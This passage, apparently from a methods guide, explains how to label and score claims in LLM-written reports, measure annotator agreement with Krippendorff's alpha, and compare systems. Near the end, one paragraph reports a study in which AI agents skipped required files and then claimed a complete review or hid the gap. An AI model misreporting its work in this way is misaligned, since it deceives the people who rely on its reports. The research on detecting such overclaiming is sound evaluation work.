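| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts did better with the agent than either had done alone. The experts had been right about 87 sentences on their own and the agent about 104 (73 percent), but after the review the experts were right about 115. In the 40 cases where the agent was right and the experts had been wrong, they accepted the correction 32 times. In the 23 cases where the experts had been right and the agent was wrong, they gave up the correct answer four times, which is 17 percent of those cases and 3 percent of all the hidden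 sentences.

The main weakness of reviewing only disagreements is that no one rechecks a sentence when the expert and the agent make the same mistake, as they did on 16 sentences. A later, stronger agent may notice the mistake, but only if the project has more than one review round.

The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours. On the test set, the first round of labelling used 65.5 percent of the experts' time, and the three reviews used the rest. The reviews got smaller as disputes were settled, with 361 sentences needing attention in the first, 247 in the second and 182 in the third. Reviewing fewer disputes could still achieve much of the improvement. In a simulation where experts reviewed a random half of the disputes in each round, accuracy on the hidden sentences reached 85.3 percent after three rounds.

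Huang and colleagues then used the final labels to test their own checking agent, DeepFact-Eval. It was 83 percent accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87 percent with GPT-5. Versions of this agent had proposed changes to the labels in the second and third reviews, so it probably had the same kind of advantage as Cecil and Freedman's judge. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per sentence. Checking sentences in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 and the accuracy to 76 percent. Much of the agent's work was finding and reading papers, which a judge with a complete fact list wouldn't have to do.

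### Can a judge separate refuted from confabulated?

The DeepFact-Eval scores don't show whether a judge can tell refuted claims from confabulated ones, because the researchers merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into a single "unsupported" label before calculating the scores.

Chung and colleagues kept three labels: "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed". "Not Addressed" corresponds to confabulated. "Not Supported" is a little broader than refuted, because it also covers statements that the record supports only in part. Most of the clinicians' disagreement involved these two labels.

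The judge in this study, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned "Not Supported" too often and "Not Addressed" too rarely compared with the clinicians. Merging the two labels raised its agreement with the clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points on summaries written by doctors. Those summaries contained many details that weren't in the available notes, so the judge had many chances to make this mistake.

In one published example, the judge gave two statements different labels for the same reason. It labelled a patient's history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, "Not Supported" and the patient's vomiting "Not Addressed", in both cases because the notes it had retrieved didn't mention the condition. It may have treated the patient's other heart problems as partial support for the first statement, but nothing in its explanation contradicts the diagnosis. A Satyrn annotator would label both statements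 confabulated.

Kasner and colleagues' models also tended to label errors "contradictory" when people had labelled them "not checkable". These two categories roughly match refuted and confabulated. When a model marked an error that crowd workers had labelled "not checkable", the models chose "contradictory" 52 times and "not checkable" 32 times, on average. When people had chosen "contradictory", the models usually agreed, choosing it 577 times and "not checkable" 29 times. Some of the differences may be the crowd workers' mistakes, since fewer than half of their checked annotations were correct.

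A judge with this bias could label the right share of claims as factual but too many as refuted, which would lead the evaluator to fix the wrong problem.

The judges in these two studies were models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may separate the labels better. An evaluator can test a new judge on claims that people have already adjudicated and count how often it confuses the labels in each direction. It may also help to make the judge quote the fact that contradicts a claim, or show the calculation, before it can choose "refuted".

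The choice of evidence still affects how often the distinction arises. Cecil and Freedman's fact-checkers recorded that they had found evidence against 61 percent of sections and had inferred an error from a lack of evidence in 9 percent. With the whole web available, they could refute most of the errors they found, as Thomson and Reiter's basketball annotators could.

A language model may also be less reliable when it checks claims it wrote itself. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) asked GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM-4, to check claims from invented news stories that the two models had written. Each model made more mistakes on claims from its own stories than on claims from the other's. A difference in difficulty between the two sets can't fully explain this, since each model did worse on a different set. Both models are from 2024 and newer ones may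 differ, but using a different model to check the claims than the one that wrote them is an easy precaution.

In that study, search results reduced the number of claims that GPT-4 declined to judge but increased the number it judged wrongly. The model tended to guess even when the search found nothing. The judge's instructions in a three-label study should therefore specify what to do when the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim.

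### Mistakes in published labels

Some evaluators save time by testing their judge on an existing labelled dataset. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked how reliable those labels are, using 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example has a statement, a document and a label for whether the document supports the statement.

Four language models labelled every example. When a model disagreed with the published label, other prompted judges assessed its reasoning. This left 344 examples where a model had given a complete and coherent argument against the label. Two of the researchers then read each example, which took about four minutes.

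The researchers concluded that 117 of the published labels were wrong and that 159 examples were ambiguous. The model was clearly mistaken in only 68 cases. This means that at least 6.6 percent of the full set was mislabelled and at least 9.1 percent was ambiguous. The true figures could be higher, because nobody reviewed examples where all four models agreed with the published label. The researchers had also removed many vague statements before they started.

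Incomplete or indirect information in the document was the most common source of ambiguity, at 38 percent. Another 30 percent came from wording with more than one meaning, and 20 percent depended on outside knowledge. In one example, an annotator had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Rounding and numerical precision accounted for 10 percent.

These faults affected how the models ranked. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among the nine systems compared.

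Published labels can miss errors or mark errors that aren't there. Cecil and Freedman asked doctors to review sections from MedExpert, another dataset of medical answers, where GPT-5 disagreed with the existing labels. The doctors found an error in 51 of 65 sections that only GPT-5 had marked, and no error in 27 of 59 sections that only the original annotators had marked. MedExpert uses a narrower definition of error focused on clinical harm, so some of these disagreements are differences of scope rather than mistakes. A judge's disagreement with a published label is a reason to reread the claim, and shouldn't automatically count against either the judge or the label.

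### A procedure for a three-label study

The following procedure combines the methods that worked in these studies. The details are suggestions for a project about the size of Satyrn's, and a smaller one could shorten some steps.

1. **Write the rules.** Put the definitions, the method for dividing claims and the borderline cases in one document, and give it to both the annotators and the LLM judge. Test the judge with and without worked examples. Nine examples improved 11 of the 12 models that Seo and colleagues tested, but five examples helped one of Kasner and colleagues' models and made another worse.

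2. **Run a pilot.** Ask the annotators to label five or ten reports, compare their labels and revise the rules. Time the work as well. At the pace of Chung and colleagues' clinicians, two people would need about 256 hours in total to label 3,200 claims each, though a short fact list should make them faster. Divide the work into short sessions.

3. **Add hidden test claims.** Put claims with known labels into extra copies of some reports, and leave those copies out of the final scores. To make a refuted claim, change Oregon's median wildfire from 280 to 820 acres. For a confabulated one, add a cause that the fact list doesn't mention. Include correct calculations too, so that an annotator can't pass by rejecting everything, and record the results for each label separately. Make sure that the rest of the report doesn't give the answer away.

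4. **Have two people label every report independently.** Hide the system's name and the other person's labels. A second annotator who can see the first one's work may simply agree with it.

5. **Use a model to look for missed errors.** Run the judge after the annotators have finished, so that its output can't influence them. Choose a model that didn't write any of the reports, and have it give the relevant fact or calculation for each label. Treat its findings as claims to review, without changing any labels yet.

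6. **Adjudicate the disputes and a random sample of the agreed claims.** The sample is the only way to find mistakes that both annotators and the judge have made. If 100 randomly chosen claims contain no mistakes, the rate among the other agreed claims is probably below 3 percent. If there are several mistakes, review more claims before calculating any scores.

The adjudicator should label each claim from the evidence before reading any comments. The adjudicator can then read the comments in random order, without being told whether a person or a model wrote them. Each comment should cite a sentence in the fact list or include a calculation, so that the adjudicator can check it instead of judging how convincing it sounds. For every claim, the adjudicator records the first label, the final label and the reason for any change.

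The evaluator can measure how easily comments sway the adjudicator by attaching a plausible but wrong comment to some of the hidden test claims. For example, a comment might argue that Oregon can't be 121 acres above the average because the fact list never gives that number. An adjudicator who then changes the label from factual to confabulated has missed that the number comes from subtracting the average from Oregon's figure. If this happens often, a second adjudicator should review the other labels that changed after the first one read the comments.

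## Measuring agreement between annotators

An evaluator should measure agreement on the labels annotators assign independently, before an adjudicator settles any disputes. High agreement suggests that other people following the same rules would produce similar labels. If agreement is low, the scores depend partly on who did the labelling.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 claims:

| Labels from the two annotators | Claims |
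|---|---|
| Both factual | 80 |
| Both refuted | 6 |
| Both confabulated | 4 |
| One factual, one confabulated | 5 |
| One refuted, one confabulated | 3 |
| One factual, one refuted | 2 |

The annotators gave the same label to 90 of the 100 claims, so their percentage agreement is 90 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) that people who pick labels at random agree half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each give the same label to a random 95 percent of items and a second label to the rest, they will agree 90.5 percent of the time, so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

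### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of claims with different labels, which is 10 percent here. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200, without replacement, are different. With 167 factual, 17 refuted and 16 confabulated labels, that chance is 29.1 percent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 10 ÷ 29.1, or about 0.66.

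Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a shorter formula for unordered labels. With two annotators and no missing labels, it becomes:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ s

Here n is the total number of labels, d is the number of claims with different labels, and s is the sum of the products of the label totals, taking each pair of different labels once. In the example:

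s = (167 × 17) + (167 × 16) + (17 × 16) = 5,783

alpha = 1 − (199 × 10 ÷ 5,783) = 0.656

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the annotators disagreed more than chance would predict. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels.

Merging refuted and confabulated into a single error label removes three of the ten disagreements. There are now 167 factual labels and 33 error labels, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 7 ÷ 5,511), or about 0.75. An evaluator who publishes separate refuted and confabulated percentages should report the 0.66 as well, because the 0.75 does not count disagreements between those two labels.

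The formula treats every disagreement as equally serious. *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, ranks its labels in the order supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted. Its agreement measure penalises a disagreement between supported and contradicted more than one between adjacent labels. The Satyrn labels have no obvious order because a confabulated claim may be true, so the formula that weights all disagreements equally suits them better.

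Krippendorff's alpha can change a lot depending on whether the points on a rating scale are treated as ordered. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rate news coverage of a political candidate on a four-point scale. Alpha is 0.76 if the points are treated as ordered and 0.48 if they aren't.

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label totals instead of pooling them. Kappa is often close to coefficients that use pooled totals, but Hayes and Krippendorff object that it can be higher when annotators consistently favour different labels, even though that difference is a sign of unreliable data.

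### What Satyrn's 0.86 measures

Sterbentz and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the Satyrn study. They calculated it from each report's ratio of factual to total claims, so it measures whether the two annotators gave reports similar scores, not whether they gave individual claims the same labels or even found the same claims. If one annotator counts 14 factual claims out of 16 in a report and the other counts 7 out of 8, both ratios are 87.5 percent, which counts as perfect agreement.

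Two annotators can have identical ratios without agreeing on a single error. In five reports of 20 claims each, for example, both annotators might mark one error in the first report, two in the second, and so on up to five in the last. Their ratios would match in every report, so alpha on the ratios would be 1. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| The 15 errors each annotator marks | Alpha on ratios | Alpha on factual or error | Alpha on three labels |
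|---|---|---|---|
| Different claims, which both annotators label confabulated | 1.00 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| The same claims, which one labels refuted and the other confabulated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

These cases are extreme, and two authors who knew the rubric well probably agreed far more than this. Similar ratios are some evidence for the overall accuracy scores. But the 0.86 can't show that the separate percentages for refuted and confabulated claims are reliable.

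Alpha also depends on how much the reports' scores differ from one another. In the next table, the annotators' scores are always ten percentage points apart. Alpha here is the version for numerical scores, which uses squared differences.

| Reports | Annotator A's scores (%) | Annotator B's scores (%) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely varying quality | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 50, 50, 90, 90 | 0.90 |
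| Similar quality | 80, 85, 90, 95 | 90, 75, 100, 85 | 0.22 |

The same effect appears in real data. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the coherence of model-written justifications from 0 to 10. The mean difference between their averaged ratings was only 0.46 points, yet alpha was −0.043 because nearly all ratings fell in a narrow range.

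The Satyrn study pooled systems whose average accuracy ranged from 48 to 89 percent, so much of its alpha of 0.86 may come from the large gaps between good and bad systems. The three language models that wrote from Satyrn's sentences had average accuracies within three points of each other, and alpha for their reports alone could be much lower.

The choice of annotators may also have raised the figure. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-analysis program, Krippendorff warns that agreement can be deceptively high among close acquaintances or people with an interest in the result. It can also be too high if annotators discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. Agreement between two of the Satyrn paper's authors is therefore weak evidence that strangers using the rubric would produce the same labels.

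### High agreement with a low alpha

When errors are rare, annotators can agree on most labels and still have a very low alpha. Cecil and Freedman, who studied chatbot answers to medical questions, published the number of times that pairs of first-pass annotators agreed about a section:

| Labels from the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both found an error | 313 |
| Neither found an error | 10,859 |
| Only one found an error | 2,045 |

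Of the 13,217 pairs, 84.5 percent agree. To calculate alpha, count both labels in every pair:

- Total labels: 2 × 13,217 = 26,434
- Error labels: (2 × 313) + 2,045 = 2,671
- No-error labels: (2 × 10,859) + 2,045 = 23,763

alpha = 1 − (26,433 × 2,045) ÷ (2,671 × 23,763) = 0.148

This matches the published value of 0.15. Sections with more annotators contribute more pairs, but weighting each section equally gives almost the same result, 0.14.

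Alpha is low because the annotators agreed less than three percentage points more often than the 81.8 percent expected by chance. Chance agreement is this high because about 90 percent of the labels are "no error", so two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would usually match.

Positive agreement is also useful because it covers only the label of interest. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a competition on fact-checking climate claims, reports it alongside alpha because alpha can be misleadingly low for rare labels. Positive agreement on errors is twice the number of agreed errors divided by the total number of error labels. For the medical answers, this is 626 ÷ 2,671, so when one annotator marked an error, the other marked one in the same section 23 percent of the time. The corresponding figure for "no error" is 91 percent.

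*Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which describes a system that summarises humanitarian sources, treats percentage agreement and PABAK as more informative than alpha when labels are this uneven. For judgments of whether retrieved text was relevant, it reports 83.1 percent agreement, a PABAK of 0.662 and an alpha of 0.305. With two labels, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus one, which sets the agreement expected by chance at 50 percent, however rare one label is.

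That assumption is risky when the goal is to find errors. Suppose one annotator marks five errors in 100 claims and the other labels everything factual without reading it. They agree on 95 percent of claims and PABAK is 0.90, but alpha is −0.02. Alpha is the better warning because the second annotator's labels contain no information about which claims are wrong.

Krippendorff's alpha can be very unstable when there are few errors. If two annotators agree that 98 claims are factual and one is an error, but disagree about another, alpha is 0.66. If one of them then relabels the agreed error as factual, alpha drops to −0.01. The evaluator should publish the counts as well as the coefficient, so that readers can see how many claims the coefficient depends on.

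Alpha can also be low when errors are very common. Cecil and Freedman selected sections for adjudication because something suggested an error. In the subset that two doctors reviewed, they agreed that 90 sections had errors and two were correct, and they disagreed on 22. Agreement was 81 percent, but alpha was 0.05. With so few correct sections, the data can't show much about whether the doctors could tell correct sections from incorrect ones.

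### Agreement on what counts as a claim

Alpha on labels requires a shared list of claims, so agreement about that list has to be measured separately. Cecil and Freedman asked annotators whether each section contained a claim, and alpha for that decision was 0.79. The task was fairly easy, since the annotators didn't have to divide the text themselves and most sections without claims were headings. They also didn't have to agree on how many claims a section contained.

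Ordinary alpha doesn't fit when annotators divide the text themselves. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news articles, explains that alpha assumes a fixed set of items, while one annotator may mark a passage that another leaves out. Researchers commonly use two overlap measures instead. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared claims divided by the number of distinct claims the two annotators found between them. F1 is twice the number of shared claims divided by the sum of the two annotators' totals. If one annotator finds 16 claims in a report, the other finds 18, and they share 14, Jaccard similarity is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.70, and F1 is 28 ÷ 34, or 0.82.

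Agreement between the *ClaimPT* annotators was only 0.50 F1, or 0.54 when counting only material that both had annotated. *VISTA* (2025), a study of factual claims in dialogue, reports an average F1 of 0.86. Its annotators all started with the same list of claims extracted by software, which they could add to, edit or cut, and this probably raised their agreement.

Calculating alpha from shared claims alone can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose the two annotators of the 100 claims had each found five more that the other skipped, perhaps vague phrases like Oregon's "diverse landscapes", and had labelled all ten confabulated. F1 for claim identification would be 0.95. But including the ten extra claims, with "not a claim" as a fourth label, would lower alpha from 0.66 to 0.55. An evaluator could report both values of alpha.

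Marked spans, the stretches of text that annotators highlight as errors, are harder to compare because they can overlap only partly. One annotator might mark "280 acres" and another "a median of 280 acres". Kasner and colleagues give partial credit according to the number of shared characters. All nine characters of the shorter span are among the 21 in the longer one, so precision is 9 ÷ 9, recall is 9 ÷ 21, and F1 is 0.60.

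They calculate this score twice, once counting any overlapping errors and once counting only those in the same category. For errors in texts written from data, their human annotators averaged 0.21 on the first version and 0.13 on the second. They also use gamma, which extends alpha to spans by finding the best alignment between two sets of spans and comparing their differences with the differences expected by chance.

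Texts in which one or both annotators mark no errors need a separate rule, because there are no pairs of spans to compare. Kasner and colleagues give a score of 1 if neither annotator marks anything. If only one does, the score is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of marked spans, so three spans give 0.25. They also report the correlation between annotators' error counts per text. Like agreement on Satyrn's ratios, this correlation can be perfect even if the annotators never mark the same words.

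Agreement also varies with the type of error. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three annotators marked errors in model-written texts. Alpha was 0.37 for labels compared token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), but close to zero for the "misleading" category. An evaluator who adds a "misleading" tag to the Satyrn labels should measure agreement on it separately before publishing any totals.

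### How high should alpha be?

ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* lists minimum alpha values of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900, citing Krippendorff. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as the accepted threshold in their field. These cut-offs are conventions, and the right minimum depends on how the evaluator will use the labels. An alpha of 0.66 might be enough to show that one system is far less accurate than another, but not to rank two systems that are a few points apart.

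The evaluator should choose the minimum acceptable agreement before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to accept a near miss. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two ways of answering questions from documents, set its minimum in advance for an automatic scorer that judged whether the evidence supported each claim. The scorer had to agree with each human annotator on at least 70 percent of claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40. A corrected version failed because it agreed with the two annotators on only 69 and 65 of 100 claims.

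Rare labels also need a large sample. ATLAS.ti recommends enough data for at least five chance agreements on each label. If two annotators each label 4 percent of claims refuted, they would both choose that label by chance for 0.16 percent of claims. A project would need about 3,125 claims to get five such matches, nearly as many as in the whole Satyrn study. A smaller project can still calculate alpha, but the result will be weak evidence of agreement on its rarest label.

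### Mistakes that annotators share

Even a perfect alpha doesn't show that the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses of an event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, if a report repeated the faulty comparison in the Lake County fact list, two careful annotators would both label it factual. Annotators also count as agreeing when they all miss an error, as Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators often did.

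Krippendorff distinguishes replicability, meaning that different people produce the same labels, from accuracy, meaning that the labels match a trusted standard. Alpha between annotators measures replicability, while hidden test claims and a review of claims the annotators agreed on can measure accuracy. If discussion or extra training raises alpha, the annotators may only have learned to make the same mistakes, and checking whether error recall also rises helps detect this.

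### What to report

An evaluation should report F1 for claim identification, along with the number of claims each annotator found. For the labels, it should report percentage agreement and alpha on all three, with the full table of counts. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, the human annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims when deciding only whether the evidence supported each one (kappa 0.81), and on 91 when using all four verdicts (kappa 0.74).

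The report should also give each annotator's label totals. In *SimInter*, three annotators all agreed on 85.7 percent of 105 claims after the researchers merged four labels into two. But one annotator had called 68.6 percent of the claims fully supported, another 41.9 percent and the third 24.8 percent. The third seems to have required almost the same wording in the evidence, while the others accepted paraphrases. A clearer rule about paraphrases might remove much of this difference. Artstein warns in a chapter on the subject that a single overall coefficient can hide such differences.

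Agreement on the type of error needs a separate calculation that uses only the claims both annotators called errors. In the 100-claim example, the annotators agreed on the type for ten of these 13 claims, or 77 percent, and alpha is 0.55. Agreement on type bears most directly on whether an evaluator can use the labels to decide what to repair.

In the published counts from Kasner and colleagues, a language model and a crowd worker chose the same label 88 percent of the time when they had marked the same error and both called it either "contradictory" or "not checkable". But most of these errors were labelled "contradictory", so the two would often have agreed by chance. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.38.

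Each coefficient should also have a confidence interval. Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping, which draws thousands of random samples from the annotated data and recalculates alpha for each. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The same samples give the chance that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum. In their news-coverage example, alpha is 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value has about a 1 percent chance of being below 0.70 and a 95 percent chance of being below 0.80.

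For the 100-claim example, the approximate interval for the alpha of 0.66 is 0.47 to 0.84, which is too wide to tell whether agreement meets even the 0.667 minimum. The 77 percent agreement on the type of error is even less certain because it is based on only 13 claims, and its interval is about 50 to 92 percent.

Those intervals assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same report often share a subject, a fact list and a source of confusion. One ambiguous phrase, such as "all counties" in the Lake County report, can cause several disagreements at once. The evaluator should therefore resample whole reports instead of single claims, which will usually give a wider and more realistic interval.

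## Turning labels into scores and comparing systems

Once the labels are final, the evaluator divides the number of claims with each label by the total number of claims. The factual fraction is the report's accuracy. For example, if 15 of a report's 20 claims are factual, two are refuted and three are confabulated, the fractions are 75, 10 and 15 percent.

### Averaging by report or by claim

An evaluator can combine several reports into one score by averaging the reports' percentages or by pooling their claims. Suppose one report has four claims, all factual, and another has 20 claims, ten of them factual. The reports score 100 and 50 percent, so their average is 75 percent. Pooling the claims gives 14 factual claims out of 24, or 58 percent.

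The average by report estimates how accurate a single report is likely to be, which matters to a reader who receives just one. The pooled figure estimates the probability that a claim picked at random from all the reports is factual. The two differ when long reports are more or less accurate than short ones. Averaging by report also gives each claim in the four-claim report five times the weight of a claim in the longer one, so a few very short reports can shift the result. Accuracy is undefined for a report with no claims, so the evaluator needs a rule for such reports.

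Either method is legitimate, but comparing one system's average with another's pooled score isn't. Sterbentz and colleagues seem to use both, with averages in their main results table and shares of all claims in a chart.

### The Satyrn results

The table gives the average fractions for each system in the 2024 study. Newer models have since replaced all the ones it tested.

| What the model received | Model | Factual | Refuted | Confabulated |
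|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | GPT-4 | 47.7% | 10.8% | 41.6% |
| Data files (Code Interpreter) | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 33.7% | 9.3% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | Mistral-7B | 54.8% | 31.4% | 13.8% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | Mixtral-8x7B | 62.8% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Satyrn's results as tables | GPT-4 | 83.2% | 3.2% | 13.6% |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
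| Satyrn's results as sentences | Mixtral-8x7B | 86.3% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Satyrn's results as sentences | GPT-4 | 86.3% | 1.1% | 12.6% |

Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by 34 points when it received sentences instead of tables. Four-fifths of that gain came from a drop in refuted claims, from 31 to 4 percent. The tables and sentences came from the same queries, so Mistral-7B probably had the information it needed in the tables but misread it. GPT-4 could already read the tables, and sentences raised its accuracy by only three points. Over 90 percent of its remaining errors were confabulated claims, so a developer using GPT-4 would gain more by discouraging unsupported commentary than by changing the data format again.

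The split also affects which model looks best. Mistral-7B had the highest accuracy, but GPT-4 had the fewest refuted claims. Leaving out confabulated claims shows how often each model was right when the evidence could confirm or refute a claim. By that measure, GPT-4 writing from sentences scores 98.7 percent (86.3 ÷ 87.4) and Mistral-7B scores 95.9 percent.

This measure can also mislead. GPT-4 without data scores 82 percent on it and Code Interpreter scores 63 percent, even though only Code Interpreter had the data. GPT-4 without data scores higher partly because it made many vague statements that were almost bound to be true.

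### How fair the comparison is

GPT-4 without data made far fewer claims than the other systems because many of its sentences contained placeholders instead of figures. Its 48 percent therefore covers only the few claims it made. This result is useful for showing what happens without data, but few people would write a statistical report that way.

Code Interpreter often failed to produce a report, so the researchers had to rerun many prompts until it did. Its score of 57 percent excludes the failed attempts, so it overstates what a user would get from a single try. Evaluators should publish the failure rate alongside the accuracy of successful attempts.

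A similar problem arises when a developer tests a model at several settings and publishes the best result. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A user who runs the model at one setting may see lower scores.

Limits on file size also kept Code Interpreter out of three of the eight domains (the courts, wildfires and business), while the other systems' averages cover all eight. If those three domains were easy for Satyrn, its advantage would look too large. But even if Satyrn with GPT-4 was perfect in all three, its average in the other five would be (8 × 86.3 − 3 × 100) ÷ 5, or 78 percent, assuming each domain has equal weight. That is still 21 points above Code Interpreter.

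A similar calculation helps show how much it matters that the evidence came from Satyrn's own fact lists. If every confabulated claim by Code Interpreter were true but missing from the list, its accuracy would rise from 57 to 66 percent, still well below Satyrn's. The same assumption would raise the accuracy of GPT-4 without data from 48 to 89 percent. Those claims are unlikely to all be true, but the large increase shows how much that system's score depends on the evidence.

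Satyrn's large lead over Code Interpreter therefore looks secure for the models of the time.

### Coverage and the reward for saying little

A report on Lake County could be 100 percent factual even if it said only that the poverty rate fell from 8.74 percent in 2010 to 6.58 percent in 2020.

Coverage is the share of required facts that a report states correctly. Satyrn's blueprint for this type of report requires eleven facts, one for each sentence in the Lake County fact list. The one-sentence report covers two, or 18 percent. The report Mistral-7B wrote from Satyrn's sentences covers all eleven, although only 78 percent of its claims are factual. Placeholders and failed attempts also lower coverage, but they don't affect the accuracy score.

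The difference also matters for longer reports. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) tests systems that search for information and write long reports. Its checking agent sorts each report's statements into right, wrong and unknown, which roughly match factual, refuted and confabulated.

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |
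| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |

The accuracy is almost the same, but Gemini's reports contain more than three times as many correct statements and more than twice as many wrong ones. Which report is better depends on how many of the extra statements the reader needed, and a count can't show that without a list of required facts. The paper suggests a possible trade-off between accuracy and length, but Gemini had both the most statements and the highest accuracy of the systems listed.

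When no blueprint exists, someone has to list the required facts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes a competition in which systems wrote 250-word background reports on 30 news articles. Assessors first researched each article, sometimes for several hours, and wrote the questions that a good report should answer, with short answers. Each report then received a supportive score for the answers it gave and a contradictory score for the answers it got wrong, both from 0 to 1.

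The report system with the highest supportive score had a supportive score of 0.230 and a contradictory score of 0.013. The word limit and fixed collection of source documents made a supportive score near 1 unrealistic. Even so, the reports left out far more than they contradicted. The contradictory score may understate inaccuracy, though, because it ignores false claims on subjects outside the assessors' answers.

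Five runs from one team had the lowest contradictory scores in the competition, 0.002, and would have ranked first on errors alone, even though the team's systems often printed the prompt instead of a report.

Coverage has the opposite weakness, since a longer report has more chances to include each required fact. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one remedy for HealthBench, a test that marks answers to health questions against a list of criteria. An answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for each extra 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 had a higher raw score than GPT-5 (64.2 against 63.1), but its answers were much longer, and after the adjustment it scored lower (50.9 against 57.7). A simpler remedy is a word limit for every system, as in the DRAGUN competition.

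A report can also mislead by omission. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that had to review a set of files. In 67.9 percent of runs, they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An annotator with a log of the agent's actions could label a claim of completeness as refuted, but when a report doesn't mention the gap, there is no claim to label, and only a coverage check would find the omission.

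### Weighting errors by severity

A wrong headline figure and a wrong background detail count equally in the basic fractions, but severity weights make the more important error count more. Zhang and colleagues gave questions four points if a reader had to know the answer, two if it was good to know and one if it was nice to know.

The same weights can apply to claims. Suppose a report has one main result worth four points, two comparisons worth two each and four background details worth one each, for a total of 12. With one error, the unweighted accuracy is six out of seven, or 86 percent, whichever claim is wrong. The weighted accuracy is 67 percent if the main result is wrong and 92 percent if a background detail is.

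Weights can also reflect the type of error. When refuted and confabulated claims count equally, Mistral-7B's reports from Satyrn's sentences have an error rate of 10.9 percent and GPT-4's have a rate of 13.7 percent. If a confabulated claim counts only a quarter as much as a refuted one, the weighted rates are 5.6 percent for Mistral-7B and 4.3 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4 ranks ahead whenever a confabulated claim counts less than about half as much as a refuted one.

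The right weight depends on what readers will do with the report, so the evaluator can't calculate it. Unsupported advice may be harmless in a school project but dangerous in a medical summary. The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the results, publish the unweighted fractions as well, and check whether other reasonable weights change the ranking. If annotators assign severity, the evaluator also needs to measure how well they agree on it.

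### How precise the score is

The Satyrn study's 200 reports work out at 25 for each of the eight rows in its table of results, with an average of about 16 claims per report. Suppose 86 percent of a system's 400 claims are factual. If the claims are independent, the margin for a 95 percent interval is:

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 400) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

Claims in the same report usually aren't independent. The within-report correlation measures how closely their errors are related, with 0 meaning that knowing one claim is wrong tells you nothing about the others. With 16 claims per report and a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.5, so the margin grows by a factor of √2.5, from 3.4 to 5.4 points. The 400 claims then give as much information as 160 independent ones.

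The three models that wrote from Satyrn's sentences scored between 86 and 89 percent, so we can't rank them on this evidence. The 29-point gap between Satyrn and Code Interpreter is larger than the margin of error, which would be about 11 points even if Code Interpreter wrote only 15 reports of 16 claims each.

Labelling more reports narrows the margin more than labelling more claims in each. Labelling eight random claims from each of 50 reports, still 400 labels in total, would give a margin of 4.4 points if the correlation were the same. Resampling whole reports, the method suggested earlier for Krippendorff's alpha, gives an interval without estimating the correlation separately.

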